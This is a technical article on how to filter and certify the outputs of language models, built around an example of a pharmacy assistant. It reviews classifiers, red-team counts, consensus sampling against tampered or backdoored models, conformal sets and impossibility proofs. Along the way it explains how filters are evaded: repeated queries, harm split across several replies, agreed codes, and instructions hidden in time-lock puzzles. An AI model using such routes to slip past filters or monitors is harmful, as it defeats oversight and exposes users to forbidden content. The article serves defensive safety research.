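Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version of this system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

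The average hides large differences between subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of protection. A pharmacy should expect a rate closer to the higher figure, because most of its customers ask about medicines, and an acceptable answer about ibuprofen closely resembles a forbidden one.

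Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the conversation before it. They then paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries by attackers | Weaknesses per million queries |
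|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The counts are small. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four weaknesses, so finding two could be luck. Finding five instead of the roughly eleven expected at the old rate is stronger evidence of an improvement. None of these figures can be used as the miss rate m in the formula, because they count the successful methods that attackers found, not the share of harmful replies that passed.

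The two-stage system reduces the compute needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger classifier, which uses roughly three times as much compute per exchange and makes the decision. The small classifier still accounts for about 77% of the total compute because it runs on every exchange.

Using two classifiers in sequence reduces false alarms but adds misses, because the second checks only the replies the first flags. Suppose the pharmacy puts a classifier that takes little compute in front of its existing filter, and this classifier misses 1% of doses and flags 10% of acceptable replies. If the two make errors independently, the combined false-alarm rate falls from 25% to 2.5%, but the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Together they divide the odds of a dose by about 89, while the existing filter alone divides them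 by 750. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though this sent many harmless exchanges to the second.

Their final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the language model has already computed while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra compute. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The whole system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, or about 1% of the compute used to run the assistant if the older figure of 23% still applies.

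In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the flagged exchanges may have been genuine requests for forbidden help. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The earlier two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the paid programme later found such methods for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

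### Where bad outputs still pass

A filter learns to recognise the kinds of harm that people labelled. Xu and colleagues' safety classifier, built for insults and hate speech, flagged only 9.6% of messages about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. Their topic classifier, trained on those subjects, recognised 71% of the messages about medical advice. If the pharmacy's labellers marked only amounts as doses, the filter might pass "every four hours is fine", which a parent would also use to decide how much medicine to give.

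The measured miss rate will not reveal this kind of gap, because the test set uses the same labels. Suppose 1% of the doses in replies to the parent's question are of a kind that nobody labelled, and the filter passes all of them. The pharmacy would measure a miss rate of 0.1%, but the real rate would be 1.1%, and 0.5% of returned replies would contain a dose instead of 0.05%. Pharmacists can find such cases by reading a random sample of accepted replies without looking at the filter's scores.

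Other bad outputs look harmless without their context, like the earlier "Yes, that's right" in reply to a suggested dose. Giving the filter the whole conversation helps, though how much depends on the task. In the BlenderBot experiment, a classifier that received the earlier turns had an F1 score of 80.8 out of 100 on provoked conversations, compared with 78.3 for one that received only the latest message. Some context is not in the conversation. If the assistant writes "follow the second line of the table on the box", only someone who can see the box knows that this is a dose.

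Harm can also come from several replies combined. The assistant might tell a parent how much a bottle of syrup holds, and three messages later say how many days it lasts a six-year-old. Both replies look like product information, but together they give the daily dose. A filter that judges each reply separately will pass both. An exchange classifier could connect the two replies if its training data included such cases, but not if the parent asked the questions in separate chats.

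Customers can also ask again. With one draw per request, the leaflet request returns a dose 0.1% of the time, but a customer who sends it 100 times has a 9% chance of getting one, and one who sends it 1,000 times has a 61% chance. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, the odds of an unacceptable reply also rose by about 15% with each further message, which they attribute to people discovering the particular chatbot's weaknesses. The pharmacy can count rejections and send a customer to the pharmacist after two or three, but on a public website the same person can reset the count by opening a new chat.

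## Bounds on bad outputs that can be proved

Testers can measure a filter's miss rate only on prompts they thought of, and a customer can always write another. A proof can cover every prompt. Best-of-n, for example, provably makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference model does. But a customer who finds the right wording can make the reference model more likely to give a bad response, which raises the limit on how likely best-of-n is to give it. A stronger guarantee needs a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

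### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Emde and colleagues obtain such a limit with a method called VALID, which uses two language models. The main model, L, reads the customer's message x and writes the responses. A small guide model, G, has learned only from text on the permitted subject, and it gives each response a probability without seeing the message. The software does the following:

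1. Sample a response y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute log₂ of L(y|x)/G(y), which measures how much more likely the response is under the main model than under the guide.
3. Return the response if this number is at most k × N, where k is a threshold set by the deployer.
4. Otherwise sample again. After T rejected responses, return a fixed refusal.

At k = 2, the software accepts a response if the main model's token probabilities are, on geometric average, at most four times the guide's. In an example from the paper, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The software accepts the response if the guide gives each token 0.05, a ratio of 2 per token, and rejects it if the guide gives each token 0.01, a ratio of 10. The total ratio grows with every token, so the threshold has to grow with N.

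For every prompt x, the theorem is:

probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The software can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of drawing and accepting y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on any one draw, and at most T times that over T draws. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt. A string of odd symbols in the prompt may make the main model almost certain to write a plan for tax fraud, but it also raises the ratio of L(y|x) to G(y), so the software rejects the plan.

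If the guide assigns probability 0.01 to each token of a ten-token response, then with k = 2 and T = 5 the bound is 2²⁰ × 5 × 0.01¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. For an on-topic response of the same length with probability 0.3 per token, the bound is about 31. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict that response, which is what the deployer wants.

The bound is much weaker for short responses. For a three-token reply such as "200 mg." with the same 0.01 per token, it is 2⁶ × 5 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

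### One string at a time

The theorem limits the probability of each response separately, but a deployer cares about the total probability of all bad responses. Adding up the bounds for every forbidden response of length N gives 2^(kN) × T × G(F), where G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives those responses. In the ten-token example, this sum is below 1 only if G(F) is below about 2 in 10 million. If a forbidden message could use any of 22 words in each of its ten positions, it would have about 27 trillion versions. With a bound of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on each version, the total would be about 1.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

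Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the sum in practice, because the forbidden responses are too many to list and too hard to define. They instead certify the worst case, the largest bound on any single forbidden response, which they estimate from a finite set of examples. Their target of about 10⁻⁹, for a service that can tolerate one bad output a year, applies to this worst case, so meeting it does not ensure that the total stays within one a year. If 10,000 forbidden responses each had a bound of 10⁻⁹, the total could be as high as 10⁻⁵, or about 3,150 bad outputs a year at ten requests a second.

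They tested VALID on three subjects:

| Permitted subject | Main model | Size of guide | Off-topic test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | The same, plus other kinds of news |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions on other subjects, such as geography |

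With k set so that the software wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic text, at least 95% of the off-topic texts for each of the three subjects had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the main model's probability for the same text under an ordinary prompt.

Certifying the worst off-topic text means rejecting more on-topic answers. For medical questions, a limit of 10⁻⁵ rejected 15% of them when the software drew only once. Emde and colleagues measured the effect on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, counting an answer only if the model got it right and the correct written answer also passed the check. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing up to T draws recovers many of the rejected answers and loosens the bound only by a factor of T.

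The guide can be far weaker than the main model because it only has to distinguish between subjects, but it can't assess an answer's meaning in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to "How often should I shower?" A tax chatbot's guide would give that answer the same probability in both cases. The researchers suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the subject is part of the text the guide scores.

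VALID would therefore stop the pharmacy's assistant from helping with tax fraud, but it would do little about doses. The pharmacy could train the guide only on replies without doses, but those would still include "We sell ibuprofen in 200 mg tablets", which is worded much like a dose. Emde and colleagues expect a small guide to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings. The theorem would still hold, but the guide would give doses too high a probability for the bound to exclude much.

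### Agreement among several models

A deployer can also prove a bound without defining a permitted subject, by using several models and trusting only some of them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models, of which at least s are safe, though the deployer doesn't know which. (Here k is a number of models, not VALID's threshold.) The software then runs up to R rounds:

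1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample a response y from it.
2. Ask every model for the probability it gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If no round ends in acceptance, abstain.

Suppose the pharmacy uses three models and assumes two are safe. Models A and B almost always follow the rule, but someone has tampered with C. For simplicity, each kind of reply below has only one wording, and the probabilities are invented.

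| Reply | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 59% |
| Product information | 0.299 | 0.599 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.316 | 55% |
| Dose | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.3% |

Model C proposes doses constantly, but the software rejects nearly all of them because A and B would hardly ever write one. Returning the reply of a randomly chosen model would give a dose 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for five rounds of consensus sampling.

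The chance of returning a particular response in one round is exactly the average of its s smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Adding up over all unsafe responses and all R rounds gives the theorem:

probability of an unsafe response ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The paper also helps explain the factor R by showing that consensus sampling behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R responses and the unsafe models could only choose which one to return, or return none. At worst, the unsafe models can pick a bad response that a safe model happened to produce.

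The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted response and R is the maximum number of rounds. In the table, Z is the sum of the fifth column, about 0.40, so five rounds end without an answer 7.7% of the time. With R = 10, Z = 0.3 and safe models whose average risk is one in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000 and the software abstains on about 2.8% of requests.

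The theorem holds for any set of unsafe responses, including harms that nobody has thought of or that a filter can't detect. Kalai and colleagues are particularly concerned with steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text or images. But a deployer who wants a numerical bound such as 10⁻⁵ must know the risk of the safe models, and measuring that risk requires someone to recognise unsafe responses.

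Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. Zero out of 30 is still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed completely, and the unsafe one gave its own images a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues present the test only as a check that the method works as the theory predicts.

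### Why safe models may fail to agree

Consensus sampling needs the safe models to give substantial probability to exactly the same responses. Kalai and colleagues call this overlap. To compute it, they take the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each response and add these up. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s. In the table, A and B have an overlap of 0.70, so Z is at least 0.35.

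With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z could be as low as 0.1. Ten rounds would then end in abstention up to 35% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would take 44 rounds, and the risk bound would rise to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

Free text has far less overlap than that. Suppose a referral can vary in wording at ten points, and each safe model chooses between two phrasings at each point with equal probability. If the models share only one of those phrasings at each point, their overlap is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, even though both always refer the parent to the pharmacist. If the third model never uses the shared wording, ten rounds end in abstention more than 99% of the time.

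This kind of vote works much better for short answers drawn from a small set. The pharmacy could have three models vote this way on which of its 40 prewritten replies to show. Those replies contain no doses, so the vote would protect against other failures, such as a tampered model that sends every worried parent the opening hours.

A harder problem is a prompt on which all the models fail. If each of the three states a dose 95% of the time when asked to complete a sentence from the leaflet, the bound is R × 0.95. With more than one round, this exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. With one round, it is no lower than each model's own rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, many of which already work on models from different developers. The bound also applies to each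 request separately, so a customer who asks repeatedly has more chances to get a dose.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the software goes back to the rejected responses and keeps the few that had the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up, for each of these, the n − s largest probabilities that the n models gave it, and returns the response with the largest total. This adds a term to the bound:

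risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the second stage returns an unsafe response. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true for a fixed Z, but the first term grows with R, and when models rarely agree, Z is so small that the extra term shrinks very slowly.

In the pharmacy's example, half of all rejected replies are doses. If every draw is treated as a separate response, the second stage returns a dose whenever at least four of the five rejected replies are doses, because C's 0.90 is the largest probability in the table. This happens in about 19% of the cases that reach the second stage. The total rate of doses rises from 0.2% to 1.7%, more than three times the original bound of 0.5%.

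In the paper's experiments with a minority of unsafe models, ordinary consensus sampling abstained on 72% of requests and had a "safe rate" of 20%, compared with 83% for the new variant. The safe rate is the share of requests that ended with a response from a safe model, whatever that response contained, so abstentions lower it. By subtraction, about 8% of requests ended with a response from an unsafe model under the original method, and about 17% under the variant. Among answered requests only, the unsafe models' share was about 28% for the original method and still about 17% for the variant. For the pharmacy, a fixed referral after R failures would also answer every customer, without adding any risk.

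### A set with at least one acceptable answer

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, offers another kind of guarantee. Instead of making a single answer trustworthy, it returns a set of answers and promises that the right one is usually in it. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, adapted this to text, where nobody can list every possible answer. Their software builds the set by sampling:

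1. Sample a response.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a score for the whole set is high enough, or if the software has reached its limit on draws. Otherwise return to step 1.

Three thresholds control these steps, and the method chooses them using calibration prompts for which someone can test whether a response is acceptable. With probability at least 1 − δ, calibration yields thresholds for which at least a share 1 − ε of future prompts will get a set containing an acceptable answer.

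Suppose the deployer tolerates failure on 10% of prompts (ε = 0.1), accepts a 5% chance of a misleading calibration (δ = 0.05) and has 100 calibration prompts. A setting that truly failed on 10% of prompts would fail on four or fewer of the 100 only 2.4% of the time, and on five or fewer 5.8% of the time. A setting therefore passes if it fails on at most four. Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the test must be stricter. With ten settings and the simplest correction, which divides the 5% by ten, a setting can fail on at most two prompts. If no setting passes, the method returns no setting and provides no guarantee.

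Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 draws per prompt. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the failure rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On trivia, scoring the set by the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by fixing the number of draws. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) later adapted the procedure to outputs written in a formal language.

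This guarantee suits a radiologist who reads several draft reports and picks one. It doesn't suit a parent on the pharmacy's website, because a set with one referral and three doses satisfies it. An extension in the same paper is closer to what the pharmacy needs. It splits the responses into sentences and keeps only those whose confidence score is above a threshold, which is calibrated so that every sentence kept is acceptable on at least a chosen share of prompts. If "acceptable" means "contains no dose", this limits how often the output contains a dose. The threshold may be so high that few sentences are kept.

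Both guarantees are averages over prompts like those used in calibration, so the method could still fail every time on the leaflet request.

### What a clean test can prove

The pharmacy can also treat the assistant as a black box and count failures. The method of Clopper and Pearson, two statisticians who published it in 1934, turns such a count into limits on the true rate. When none of n independent draws is bad, the upper limit of the 95% interval is:

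1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If none of 3,000 replies contains a dose, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.12%. If the true rate were that high, only 2.5% of such tests would find no doses. If one of the 3,000 replies contained a dose, the interval would run from about 0.0008% to 0.19%.

The limit shrinks only in proportion to the number of draws. To reach 10⁻⁹, the pharmacy would need about 3.7 billion clean replies, which would take almost 12 years at ten requests a second. Counting therefore can't replace VALID or consensus sampling at very low rates. But it needs no second model or access to probabilities, and it covers all bad outputs together instead of one string at a time.

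The result applies only to the distribution that was sampled. If the pharmacy draws 3,000 replies to the parent's question, the limit holds for that question, but the rate of bad replies to the leaflet request is still unknown.

### Bounding the rate from below

A clean test always has a lower limit of zero, so it can't distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for bad responses to a fixed prompt instead of waiting for them to turn up. They treat the possible responses as a tree, in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability. The search works like this:

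1. Start with an empty response.
2. Choose the most promising partial response found so far and compute its next-token probabilities.
3. Add each of the likeliest next tokens in turn, and have a judge check the longer text.
4. If the judge finds it harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Otherwise keep it for later, and return to step 2.

A reply that opens with "Give him 200 mg" has stated a dose no matter what follows, so the full probability of that opening counts toward the rate of replies that state one. If the search found that opening with a probability of 0.09 and "Half a tablet" with 0.02, the pharmacy would know that the true rate is at least 0.11. This lower bound can only rise as the search continues. Unlike a confidence limit, it cannot be wrong, provided that the judge is right.

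The software judges which partial responses are promising by combining their probability with a sign of harm in the model's activations. This sign is the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful responses and those for 64 harmless ones. A poor sign would waste time but could not make the bound false, because the total includes only text that the search found.

The table compares this search with ordinary sampling when each is limited to generating 1,000 tokens, enough for about 11 to 70 complete responses. All results use a temperature of 1 and restrict the model to its 20 most likely tokens.

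| Model and request | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 to 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking tools | 0 to 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 12% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

These lower bounds can refute a claim of safety. If the judge is right, a developer who promised a total rate below 10⁻⁹ on every prompt would be wrong about Llama by a factor of at least 400 on the second request. The bounds can't support such a claim, because the true rate could lie anywhere between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and several percent. The search also returns the harmful responses. In one case, it found a rare opening token after which the model named the forbidden ingredients. Nazeri and colleagues suggest using such responses to train the model further.

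For three of the four requests, the judge only checked responses against a list of three words. It would count as bad a response that named one of the chemicals in a warning, so the figures are firm lower bounds on how often those words appear but only rough evidence about harm.

### Choosing which prompts to test

To certify more than one prompt, the pharmacy has to define a distribution of prompts and draw from it at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester describes the prompts as a graph, whose nodes might be questions or concepts and whose edges join related ones. A Lumos program picks nodes at random with chosen weights, inserts them into a template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the response to a judge. It repeats this independently and computes Clopper–Pearson limits from the results.

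The pharmacy's graph might link medicines to children's ages and to ways of asking, including the leaflet request. Lumos can also test conversations. One program sends three related questions along a path in the graph, each with the earlier turns included, and counts the conversation as safe only if all three responses are safe. With a judge that reads the whole conversation, the pharmacy could catch an assistant that reveals a dose in two parts that each look harmless.

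Some published certificates establish alarmingly high minimum rates of bad outputs. At 95% confidence, Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of hostile prompts. Qwen-VL, a model that also reads images, gave wrong or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

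The result is an average, so it depends on the mix of prompts. With the pharmacy's filter and no limit on draws, a mix of 1% leaflet requests and 99% parent's questions gives a dose rate of 0.07%, while an equal mix gives 1.3%. A certificate therefore means little without the prompt distribution, and it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses other prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues also require that the runs share no memory and that the judge stay the same throughout the test, because the formula assumes that the draws are independent and identically distributed.

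### When the judge is wrong

The guarantees from conformal sets, clean tests, tree searches and Lumos all assume that the judge's verdict is correct. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if its wording overlapped enough with one written by a person, so their guarantee is about overlap. Chaudhary and colleagues let the tester use any judge, and they treat its accuracy as a separate problem.

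The judge may also miss the same bad replies as the pharmacy's filter. Suppose that 0.5% of the replies passing the filter contain disguised doses that the judge can't detect either. A test of 3,000 replies would include about 15 of them. The judge would flag none, and the pharmacy would calculate an upper limit of 0.12% when the true rate was about four times as high. A larger test would put the calculated limit even further below the true rate.

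A pharmacist who read 300 of those replies chosen at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one disguised dose. If she found none, her upper limit would be about 1.2%, ten times the judge's.

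## Why no filter can enforce every rule exactly

However many labelled examples the pharmacy collects, its filter and its judge may keep making mistakes. A filter that never errs is easy to write for some rules, but for others, results in mathematical logic from the 1930s imply that no computer program can give the right verdict on every text, whatever its training data or computing power.

### Rules that a program can decide

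A rule is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given text breaks the rule. Whether a text contains the string "mg" is decidable, because software can scan the text for that string. Whether a text is valid JSON is also decidable, which is why grammar masking can enforce that format exactly.

Suppose the assistant also writes small programs for the pharmacy's staff, and the pharmacy forbids any program that would ever delete a file. A filter can't enforce this rule exactly by searching for the delete command, since a program can contain the command and never execute it. Running the program isn't enough either, because a program that has deleted nothing after an hour might delete a file in the next minute.

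No other method works for every program. If someone had a perfect checker, anyone could write a program that does the following:

1. Apply the checker to this program's own text.
2. If the checker answers "never deletes a file", delete a file.
3. If the checker answers "deletes a file", stop without deleting anything.

Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. The argument is a variant of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. "Undecidable" means only that no single algorithm is right about every program, so a checker can still be right about most of the programs people write.

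### From rules to filters

In their preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) apply this to language models. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

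One direction is immediate, since an algorithm that decides the rule can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose that an exact filter exists. The following steps then decide the rule for any text w:

1. Try combinations of prompt and random choices one after another until the model produces w. The model can produce any string, so this search always ends.
2. Give the filter that prompt together with w.
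3. Read its verdict, which must be right because the filter is exact.

Suppose every text is a possible response to at least one prompt. An exact filter could then be used to decide whether any given text follows the rule, by searching for a prompt to which the model can give that text and running the filter on both. The search is needed because the filter also sees the prompt, and only has to be right about outputs that the model can give to that prompt. The search could take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it finish. If the rule is undecidable, no such procedure can exist, so there is no exact filter.

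For an undecidable rule, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only 1,000, adding a list of those texts with the correct verdicts would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. Correcting known errors one at a time therefore never makes a filter exact. Even a filter that makes only one kind of error, either blocking permitted texts or passing forbidden ones, makes it on infinitely many texts. Using a language model as the filter doesn't avoid this limit, because a language model is also a program.

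Small changes to a rule can move it from one side to the other:

| Forbidden text | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers, using addition only | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers, using addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that delete a file within their first million steps | Yes, by running them |
| Programs that ever delete a file | No |
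| Messages that would lead a perfect follower of instructions to do harm | No |

The follower in the last row has unlimited time and memory and carries out any program exactly. Amer and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

The pharmacy's rule isn't in the table because nobody has defined precisely which texts state a dose. The theorem applies only to rules that specify a definite set of texts. Most of the hard cases so far, such as "half of what you would take yourself", are hard because the rule is vague or the filter is poorly trained, not because of undecidability.

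### Short outputs and average errors

Every deployed chatbot has a maximum reply length, so it has a finite number of possible replies. A table with the correct verdict for each one would be an exact filter, even for a rule that is undecidable in general. If the pharmacy's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 300 tokens per reply, it has about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of full length, so nobody could build the table. A much shorter exact filter might exist, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does or how much computation it would need.

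Strictly, then, the theorem doesn't apply to any chatbot in use. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, concede the same about their own earlier argument, which used similar theory for outputs that contain programs. They cite computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice, since recognising what a hostile program will do is difficult even on real machines with limited memory.

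The theorem also counts texts without regard to how often they appear. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts that together make up only one reply in a billion. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem therefore doesn't imply a minimum error rate. Suppose 5,000 different replies made up 99.5% of the assistant's output. A pharmacist could read all of them, and the filter could pass the acceptable ones and block every other text. It would never pass a dose, and it would block an acceptable reply at most 0.5% of the time. Real replies vary too much for a list this short, but for any rule, a long enough list could achieve any error rate above zero.

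A low average error rate is little evidence of how well a filter withstands attackers. If attackers send a share α of the requests and succeed with probability σ, and each success causes harm of at least λ, the expected harm per request is at least α × σ × λ. With one hostile request in 1,000, a 5% success rate and a harm 1,000 times the value of a good answer, the expected harm per request is at least 0.05 times that value, even if the filter never fails on ordinary customers. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who forbids outputs by their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker, instead of writing "the system must never".

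### Watching actions instead of judging text

No filter can enforce the pharmacy's rule against deleting files exactly by reading a program in advance, but a monitor can do so while the program runs. It checks each action just before it happens and stops the program if that action is a deletion. Because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do, it prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that hasn't tried to delete a file.

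To enforce a rule, a monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it, and someone has to list the harmful actions beforehand. If the list only bans deleting files, a program can still destroy a customer's record by overwriting it with blanks. Writing to a file is an ordinary action, so to catch this the monitor would have to judge what the program writes.

The same problem prevents a monitor from enforcing the dose rule. The assistant's only action is sending texts, so before each one reaches a parent, the monitor would have to decide whether it states a dose, which is the same task the filter has. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor of this kind is impossible if the rule about the text is undecidable. But if the pharmacy later allows its assistant to issue refunds or change orders, it should put the limits in the payment and ordering systems instead of trying to predict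 what the assistant will do from its text.

### A broader claim that does not follow

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where he works, announced the proof in June 2026.

A filter can enforce some rules without fail. One that blocks all prompts stops every attack, though it is useless, and no prompt can get a banned string past a filter that searches the output for it. Vassilev's proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". It adapts a known result that, for large n, no checker can prove such statements even when they are true. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, since it might only need to find one forbidden word.

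NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for prompts that break their guardrails, update the guardrails against them, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The record of successful attacks is enough to justify this advice, even without the proof.

### Codes and combinations

Glukhov and colleagues describe a difficulty that affects even short outputs. Suppose a customer assigns a number of tablets to each colour and asks the assistant to answer with a colour. The reply "green" then tells only that customer the dose. Any harmless text could carry a forbidden meaning under some code. A filter that checks only the reply and has to account for every code the customer might know must therefore block everything or nothing.

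Exact filters for short outputs are still possible when a rule is a fixed set of texts, as Amer and colleagues assume. Here, whether a text is forbidden depends on who reads it. A filter that reads the whole conversation can do better, because the customer has to explain the code to the model somewhere in it. But the filter then has to interpret the explanation, which can be hard if the customer writes it as a program. Even the pharmacy's 40 prewritten replies could serve as a code if a customer got the model to choose among them according to the dose.

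Even a filter that judged every single reply correctly wouldn't stop users from combining permitted answers, like the two about the syrup bottle that together gave a daily dose. Glukhov and colleagues also discuss this problem, and conclude that developers should treat it as a computer security problem and use standard security methods, such as access controls and monitoring what users do.

### Filters that run out of time

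Even when an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for filters that check prompts and for filters that check outputs. The proofs all rely on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

Their main result uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With a starting number of 3, n = 77 and t = 10, the answer is 4. The ten squarings raise 3 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the power instead. They then get the same answer from 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4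 when divided by 77. Cryptographers believe that for large n, anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers barely help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's answer as the key. The encrypted instruction looks like random digits, so the attacker can use it in place of the random draws a language model makes when it writes text. The resulting text reads like an ordinary customer's message. Ball and colleagues construct a model that works back from this message to the draws, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish this message from an innocent one.

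Their other results change who shares a secret or what the filter checks:

| What the filter checks | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles are secure | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts, if attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All efficient ones |
| Prompts, if the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient ones |
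| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles are secure | All efficient ones, even those slower than the model |

For outputs, the constructed model hides harmful content in replies that look ordinary. Ball and colleagues define harm by a "harmfulness oracle", a function that represents the real consequences of a reply. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it. In their construction, this function solves the puzzle and classifies the reply as harmful if it finds hidden content.

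"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

### How far this applies to an ordinary chatbot

The proofs show that such models exist, but not that ordinary models resemble them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. That is a good reason for caution with a model from an untrusted source, which might contain such a hidden routine, but it is weaker evidence about a model that nobody has tampered with.

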